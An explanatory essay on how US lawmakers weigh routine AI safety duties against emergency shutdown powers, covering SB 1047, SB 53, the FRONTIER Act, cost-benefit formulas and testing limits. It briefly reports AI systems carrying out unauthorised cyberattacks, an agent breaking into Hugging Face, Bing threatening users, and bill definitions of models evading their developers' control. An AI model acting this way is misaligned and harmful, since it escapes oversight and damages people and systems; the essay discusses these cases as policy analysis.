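# Should AI regulation target routine engineering practice or rare catastrophes?

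## The dispute and the terms it uses

Lawmakers have two main ways to protect people from the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. They can require AI companies to continually test their systems, record the results, let outsiders check them and report failures, or they can authorize a government to halt a system in a crisis. American legislators have argued since 2024 over which tool to use, and over whether the law should deal with everyday failures or with disasters on a scale nobody has yet seen. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, described several bills circulating in Congress but no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

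### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper from the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, explains that during training a computer keeps adjusting the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to shrink the gap between its predictions and the actual outcomes. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to find out afterwards how the model behaves. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Alignment research is work on making models pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend.

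The laws in dispute mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and the developer's later modifications.

A routine duty is an obligation, usually to test, document, audit or report, that applies whether or not anyone suspects danger. Many of these duties centre on a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In a compliance audit, outsiders check whether a developer follows its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, they judge whether its safety practices are good enough, which is harder. The FRONTIER Act would license private bodies called independent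 verification organisations (IVOs) to make adequacy assessments.

An emergency power is a government's legal authority to restrict or halt a model quickly when the government finds serious danger. An emergency order is a use of that power against a named developer or model, and its trigger is the event or finding that permits the order.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these bills than in ordinary speech. In the FRONTIER Act it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

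- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

State bills set similar thresholds. The "single incident" wording excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small cases, however high the total. The definition also has no frequency requirement. People call such disasters rare because they expect few of them, but the bill would still cover them if they became common.

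### Two questions in one dispute

A lawmaker regulating AI has to choose what instrument a rule uses and what risk it targets, and the two choices are largely independent. "Routine" describes the instrument and "catastrophic" describes the risk, so one law can be both, although public argument tends to treat them as alternatives.

The California committee's paper was about which risk to address. It compared frontier models with automated decision systems, software that scores or ranks people and cases to guide a decision. Failures of that software are ordinary and well documented. In 2017 hundreds of American hospitals began using a tool to predict sepsis, and a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Toronto used another tool to predict bacteria levels at its beaches, which stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. In May 2025 the committee called risks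 like these concrete and common, and those of frontier models speculative and remote "for the moment", though possibly catastrophic. By December 2026 AP was reporting, as background, that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of rule.

| | Routine duty | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| **Common risks** | EU AI Act: before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must assess its risks, use high-quality data and arrange human oversight | Hypothetical: a health regulator withdraws a failing sepsis tool from every hospital overnight |
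| **Catastrophic risks** | FRONTIER Act: a yearly compliance audit of a framework that deals only with catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act: the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

The European duties in the table are law but do not yet bind anyone. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The sepsis order is a hypothetical example, because the halting powers in the American frontier bills are meant for catastrophes.

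A yearly audit aimed only at catastrophic risk causes the most confusion. The audit is routine, since a large developer would have to hire an outsider to do it every year, even if nobody suspected danger. But the auditor would have no reason to ask whether the model discriminates against job applicants or gives bad medical advice, because the framework under audit need not mention either. So someone who says that regulation should favour everyday safety practice over doomsday scenarios could support or oppose this audit. Alignment research is similarly mixed, because it is daily engineering work, but many of the people who do it worry about events that may never occur.

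### Who wants what

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for putting measurable safety work first. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete fix. She wants legislation to target failures that engineers can observe, so that lawmakers don't have to judge scenarios about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability). She also wants a confidential database, like the one in aviation, for near misses, which are failures that caused little harm but could have caused much more. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are close to her position. They hold that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

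The paper count is weaker support than it looks, because it stops at November 2023 and measures what researchers work on, which may or may not be where the danger is. Kasirzadeh objects to policy built around extinction, while the FRONTIER Act's threshold is a little over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone could accept nearly all of her argument and still want a law about disasters of that size, and she says that unlikely catastrophes should still be considered.

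Others put catastrophe first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI development a national emergency, and a new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development. This position rests on the idea that a society cannot correct its own extinction after the fact, as it can a bad hospital tool. Its adherents often want something stronger than an emergency power, which takes effect only when triggered. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence outright. It would also pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation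 In The New Congress* (2026).

Many people want both routine duties and emergency powers. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that combines mandatory incident reporting with government authority to halt catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act also combines the two. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports the bill mainly for its flexibility, since it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and relies on licensed outside bodies to judge each of the very largest developers.

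President Donald Trump comes closest to opposing both kinds of regulation. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and he encourages the industry to police itself. In September 2026 he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that consists largely of voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors. His administration has also fought modest routine duties, such as those in Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told a state senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

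Trade groups are harder to place, because a group can object to every bill as it arrives and still sincerely favour some bill in principle, and it is difficult to tell from outside. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a statement thanking a governor for vetoing an AI safety bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, also said that efforts to promote AI safety are critical.

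### SB 1047 and the veto

The veto that pleased the Chamber blocked California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener that combined routine duties with a shutdown requirement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause critical harm. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required yearly independent audits from January 2026. Before initial training, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", a phrase Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes from the bill.

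That clause became known as the kill switch, a name that blurs the distinction between a company's routine duty to keep a switch in working order every day and an official's emergency power to make the company use it. Either can exist without the other, though an emergency order against a model that nobody can turn off would achieve little.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model is used in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or handles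 sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, Wiener replied that the veto message contradicted itself by finding the bill both too weak and too strong. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped to write it. He considered the companies' safety promises admirable but unenforceable. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, added that catastrophic threats might materialise quickly, so delay was risky. Neither answered the point about small models. The press release mentions the $100 million threshold only to show how few systems the bill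 would affect.

Newsom did not mention the shutdown clause or the audits in his letter. Yet legislators dropped both from the next round of bills and kept the size thresholds he had criticised.

### What the states kept, and what returned in 2026

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers within its scope must publish a safety framework, post a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. These are routine duties about catastrophic risk, and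 most of them require disclosure. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the only shutdown requirement in a July 2025 version of the bill was that developers disclose whether they retained the ability to turn a model off.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It requires a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how both RAISE and California's SB 53 lost requirements for third-party evaluation. RAISE originally included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar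 requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Both laws leave outside audits optional. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which makes them compulsory. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed SB 315 among the state statutes on frontier safety.

None of the newer bills that the think tank CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan included a kill switch. CSIS concluded that the idea had lost traction, partly because of feedback from AI companies. Its analysis ran to June 2026, and the conclusion was soon out of date. On 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills with a halting power. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel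 Moran, would give it to the Department of Homeland Security and require companies to keep a working switch, much as SB 1047 had. Two days before the bills were introduced, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Neither bill is law. Lieu wants a vote on his before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November without the bill text, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Sponsors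 will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

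## How to weigh a disaster that has not happened

Under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, private assessors called IVOs would judge whether the very largest developers had done enough about catastrophic risk. A developer would pass if the anticipated benefits of its model outweighed the remaining risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The IVOs would use metrics they had proposed themselves. If models that an IVO had verified fell short of this standard, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the IVO's licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

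This test is fairly loose because it compares a model's total benefits with its remaining risk, so a very useful model could pass even if its developer skipped cheap precautions. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss (probability multiplied by size) of $10 billion. It passes, even if the developer could halve that loss for $100 million. Under a stricter law, the assessor would check whether each further precaution was worth its cost. Both approaches require the probability of a catastrophe, and some prominent researchers think nobody can estimate it soundly.

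### The case against probabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, transforming society over decades while people keep control of it. They argue that a sound probability comes either from records of many similar events, as when an insurer prices car cover, or from an exact model, as when a poker player calculates odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

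They add that nobody can be sure whether a policy will raise or lower the risk. Licensing might keep powerful models in a few hands, but many products would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose them all. They also object on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so for roughly this reason.

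Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protection, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. They think these policies will help whatever AI turns out to be. More cautiously, they also recommend promoting competition and open model releases, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. Although they decline to state a probability, they seem to assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, because it would otherwise be hard to justify that recommendation.

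### Acting without a number

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered an earlier version of their argument in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He also thinks the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate much existing law.

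Tokson's defense of the probability estimates themselves is less convincing. He proposes splitting AI-caused extinction into three steps that have precedents: researchers build AI more capable than people, they fail to align it, and a less capable species dies out after a more capable one displaces it. He cites games and tests on which AI already beats people for the first step, existing systems that pursued the wrong goal for the second, and extinctions caused by humans and invasive animals for the third. The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities. But if each could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. The method does at least show people which step they disagree about.

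*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to the demand for evidence on the grounds that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since a written warning can help the other side in a lawsuit. A government that waits for strong evidence may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to produce. The paper also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to look at who is asking for evidence, although a self-interested request can still be sensible.

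The most useful part of the paper by Casper and colleagues is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. One would have developers document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down, which is much milder than giving an official the power to order the shutdown.

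Narayanan and Kapoor's list also includes several of these measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two camps disagree in theory about whether to act under uncertainty, but they could probably agree on a modest disclosure law. They would still disagree about licences, bans and emergency orders, which restrict what a developer may do.

### The break-even formula

A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a disaster can still calculate how high it would have to be for a rule to pay. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes, and *C* the rule's yearly cost, including compliance and any false alarms. Without the rule, the expected yearly loss is *pL*. The rule saves *rpL* of that, so it pays when *rpL* is greater than *C*. The break-even probability is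 therefore

*p\** = *C* / (*rL*)

If a rule costs $200 million a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $100 billion loss, *rL* is $20 billion, and the break-even annual probability is $200 million divided by $20 billion, or 1%. The rule is worth its cost if, without it, the disaster would happen more often than about once a century.

This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since someone who puts the yearly risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can both support the rule without settling their differences. It does not help when the estimates are 0.1% and 10%, and the disagreements Narayanan and Kapoor describe are that wide.

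The argument about *p* also tends to hide how little anyone knows about *r*. With the cost and the loss held fixed, the break-even probability moves a long way:

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Break-even yearly probability (*p\**) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 100% |

A rule that removes less than 0.2% of the risk costs more than it saves, even if the disaster is certain to happen every year. The fraction of the risk removed, *r*, could be negative if a weak rule persuades people that a dangerous model is safe.

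A regulator with several guesses about *r* should average them, because the saving is proportional to *r*. An even chance that the rule removes 40% of the risk or none of it gives an average of 20%, and the threshold is 1% again. This shortcut fails if the rule removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher. For example, there might be two equally likely cases. In one, the yearly risk is 2% and the rule removes 10% of it. In the other, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the rule removes 30% of it. With the average risk of 1.05% and the average reduction of 20%, the rule appears to save $210 million a year and pay for itself. Calculating the saving in each case and then averaging gives only $115 million. Something like this could easily happen with AI if the most capable models are also the hardest to test.

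The size of the loss matters just as much. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe begins at $1 billion in property damage. If every disaster were only that big, the same $200 million rule, removing 20% of the risk, would break even only if a disaster were otherwise certain every year. The economic case for an expensive rule therefore depends on disasters far larger than the legal minimum.

### Fat tails and precaution

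So far *L* has been a single number, but disasters come in many sizes, and a regulator has to consider how quickly their probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a yearly probability of 10%, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundred times rarer. The $1 billion disasters then account for $100 million of expected loss a year, the $10 billion ones for $10 million and the $100 billion ones for $1 million, so an analyst could ignore the largest. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times rarer, the same three sizes account for $100 million, $200 million and $400 million, and a $1 trillion disaster adds $800 million more. Most of the expected loss then comes from the largest events, which have left the least data. Statisticians call a distribution like the second one fat-tailed.

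The economist Martin Weitzman showed that ignorance can fatten the tail of a probability distribution. If damage follows a bell curve and the analyst knows how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes are very rare. If the analyst has to infer the width from limited data, extremes become more likely because the true curve may be much wider than it looks. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman found that the tail stays fat even after the analyst has updated on the evidence.

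His "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with strong aversion to risk. Write future consumption as *c* = e^(−*z*), where *z* measures damage, and the value of one extra unit of consumption as *c*^(−*η*), where a higher *η* means greater aversion to risk. If *f*(*z*) is the probability density of the damage, the average value of that extra unit is

∫ e^(*ηz*) *f*(*z*) d*z*

The integral is finite for a bell curve, because *f*(*z*) shrinks faster than e^(*ηz*) grows, but infinite for a fat-tailed distribution, because *f*(*z*) shrinks too slowly. When the integral is infinite, a society with these preferences would pay almost anything now for slightly more protection in the worst case, and Nordhaus writes that standard analysis no longer applies.

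William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, credits Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose their distributions. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concludes that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold for many kinds of uncertainty. One way to avoid an infinite expected loss is to cap the possible loss, as regulators do whenever they give human lives a finite monetary value. The expected loss may then depend heavily on where the analyst sets the cap. For AI, the theorem is more useful as a warning against treating a few years without disaster as proof of a thin tail than as a reason to spend without limit.

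Regulators can also turn to precaution when they cannot calculate the expected harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest precautionary principle, under which regulators forbid anything that has not been proved safe. He argues that regulation creates dangers of its own, so the principle would forbid regulation too. He defends a narrower principle, under which regulators may take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic and they cannot assign reliable probabilities. They must still consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

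Tokson goes further and recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. He thinks the rule suits AI because most experts in the field see a substantial risk of catastrophe. But maximin gives a clear answer only if one policy's worst case is better than the other's. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. If they are right, either regulating or not regulating could end in catastrophe, and a lawmaker would still have to judge which is more likely to. Maximin is more persuasive for a cheap precaution, such as an incident report, that could hardly cause a disaster itself.

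### What society should pay

Some economists and philosophers have accepted rough probabilities and tried to calculate how much is worth spending on protection. They start from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies estimate from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. The usual figure is around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death.

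Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

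A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes late, leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. This figure excludes benefits to other countries. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the result does not depend on concern for distant generations.

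The result depends on the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment in which the package prevents a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. They have a firmer argument for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. By the logic of the break-even formula, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore justify spending $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same arithmetic, that money would pay for itself if it prevented a global catastrophe in roughly one world out of 65,000.

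The economist Charles Jones looks only at AI and arrives at much larger sums. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes a 1% chance of human extinction over a decade if nobody spends anything on prevention. He also assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. If a life is worth $10 million and future generations get no weight, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

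Jones tests that figure by running 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Extinction risk varies from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending can remove varies from none to all. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. As with *r*, the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is. At his central values, making it five times less effective lowers the optimum from 15.8% to zero.

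Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner offer a third estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even at the lowest risk AI experts give, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. However, their comparison assumes that the payment buys complete safety, which no known measure provides, so their figure is best read as an upper limit on what protection is worth under their assumptions.

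All three calculations support governments spending far more on AI safety than they do now, but offer much less support for any particular law. A public research programme, a yearly audit and an emergency power could each receive some of the money, and none of the calculations includes an estimate of how much risk an audit or an emergency order would remove.

### What 272 experts believe

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate probabilities is a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts rated only those they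 knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

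| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, as things are | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe under current conditions at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Adding these estimates together could count the same disaster more than once, because the categories overlap.

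The survey does not measure how much an audit or an emergency order would reduce the risk, so it cannot supply *r* in the break-even formula. Its 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, well above the 1% threshold in the worked case, and the fall from 21.5% to 12% is a reduction of about 44%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept "pragmatic efforts" vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and nobody asked them which measures would work. The 44% therefore measures their optimism about mitigation in general.

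The probabilities have weaknesses too. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averages of what the panel believes, and warn against reading them as calibrated frequencies. The panellists are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and some of them volunteered. Earlier research has found that specialists often rate extreme outcomes in their own field as much more likely than skilled forecasters do. The panellists also disagreed most about extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues note that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but if the 21.5% is ten times too high, the yearly risk is about 0.4%, and the rule in the worked case no longer pays for itself.

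The study is more useful as evidence that a large group of informed people, after reading one another's objections, did not regard these catastrophes as remote. A lawmaker who treats the probability as zero needs a reason for overruling them. The experts also largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear the main responsibility, while users and the public are the most exposed. Their ranking of the risks gives some guidance on where to look first, though it too depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth when the experts named their three greatest concerns.

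### The value of waiting

If the probabilities are this uncertain, a government may do better to put off the largest decisions and spend money on being ready for them. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a $100 billion disaster, and that a heavy rule costing $20 billion would prevent it. Imposing the rule now costs $20 billion and saves $10 billion on average. Suppose instead that the government spends $1 billion on finding out in time whether the danger is real, and imposes the rule only if it is. It then has a 10% chance of gaining $80 billion, which is worth $8 billion on average, or $7 billion after subtracting the initial spending. Waiting without spending the $1 billion would gain nothing. If the government has less than a one-in-eight chance of learning the truth and acting on it in time, the $1 billion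 costs more than it saves on average.

Winter and Bullock build a strategy on this idea. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that its dangers and benefits are very uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it and will need years to build the capacity to do so. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on getting ready. Under their plan, the government would require developers to publish some information and report the more sensitive material to a federal agency, and would later add audits. It would also protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their model weights against theft, and pay enough to hire people who could otherwise work for AI companies.

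They oppose heavy rules partly because early rules become outdated and are hard to repeal. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold for training costs. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, but a fixed cost threshold would probably have needed changing soon. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

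Delay is also risky, and their strategy is weakest where harm could be sudden and irreversible. Unlike a bad rule, which a government can eventually repeal, the theft of model weights cannot be undone. Their promise of negligible burdens also becomes harder to keep once they add audits, which they admit are more burdensome than reporting. "Almost unlimited" spending is hard to defend even on their own premises, because a government that cannot tell which preparations work could spend a great deal on useless ones.

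Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers. They agree that the classic catastrophe scenarios require quick executive action, but they fear that a government could turn such powers against its critics. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused wartime powers to punish a company for its position in contract negotiations. As an alternative to ordinary prescriptive regulation, they suggest that regulators could adopt conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified condition occurs. Such rules would help with dangers somebody had foreseen. If a danger was unforeseen, an agency with excellent information but no legal power to halt a model would have to go to Congress, which, as they point out, passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

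## What testing and alignment research can show

To use the break-even formula, a regulator needs the yearly probability of a disaster and the share of that risk a rule would remove. Testing models works well for estimating both when failures are frequent, but as failures become rarer, it soon requires more tests than anyone could run.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. "Serious cyberattack" is too vague to test, so the evaluators first identify the steps an attacker would have to take, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program and using it to move through a company's network. They turn these steps into tasks on a practice network and decide what counts as success. Ideally, human specialists attempt the same tasks for comparison.

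The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They give it tools, more time and repeated attempts, because a real attacker would do the same. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one, but over 50 independent attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may give models less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

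Next, the developer compares the result with a capability threshold, usually one set out in its safety framework. The threshold might be the ability to complete a whole attack on a well-defended network. If the model falls short, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer may add stronger safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or investigate further. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have little guidance on how to turn evaluation results into an estimate of risk.

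If a model completes an attack in a test, that is fairly conclusive evidence that it can do so, but a failure shows only that these evaluators could not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. Even a perfectly accurate result describes only a capability, while the risk also depends on who has access to the model, whether they want to cause harm and how well their targets are defended. An evaluation can therefore support the claim that a model completed three of 20 tasks within 50 attempts, but not the claim that the chance of a catastrophic attack is below 1% a year.

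Other evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers can calculate how reliable these rates are.

### The rule of three

Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 requests at random from a medical chatbot's real traffic and find dangerous answers to 50 of them. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8% to 6.5%. This estimate is precise enough to compare two products or to see whether a fix has halved the rate.

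Now suppose they find no failures at all. Let *p* be the probability of failure in each trial, and assume that the *n* trials are independent. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run still allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

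*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, 1,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 0.3%, and 3 million put it below one in a million. But if people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

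A thousand bad answers a day may be tolerable if each does little harm, but a catastrophe matters even if it is very rare. The $200 million rule in the earlier worked case breaks even at a 1% yearly probability of disaster, or about one disaster a century. At a billion uses a day, that is one disaster in every 36.5 trillion uses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, evaluators would need about 110 trillion trials without a disaster, equal to 300 years of normal use. Regulators therefore cannot use this kind of testing to determine whether the yearly risk is above or below 1%.

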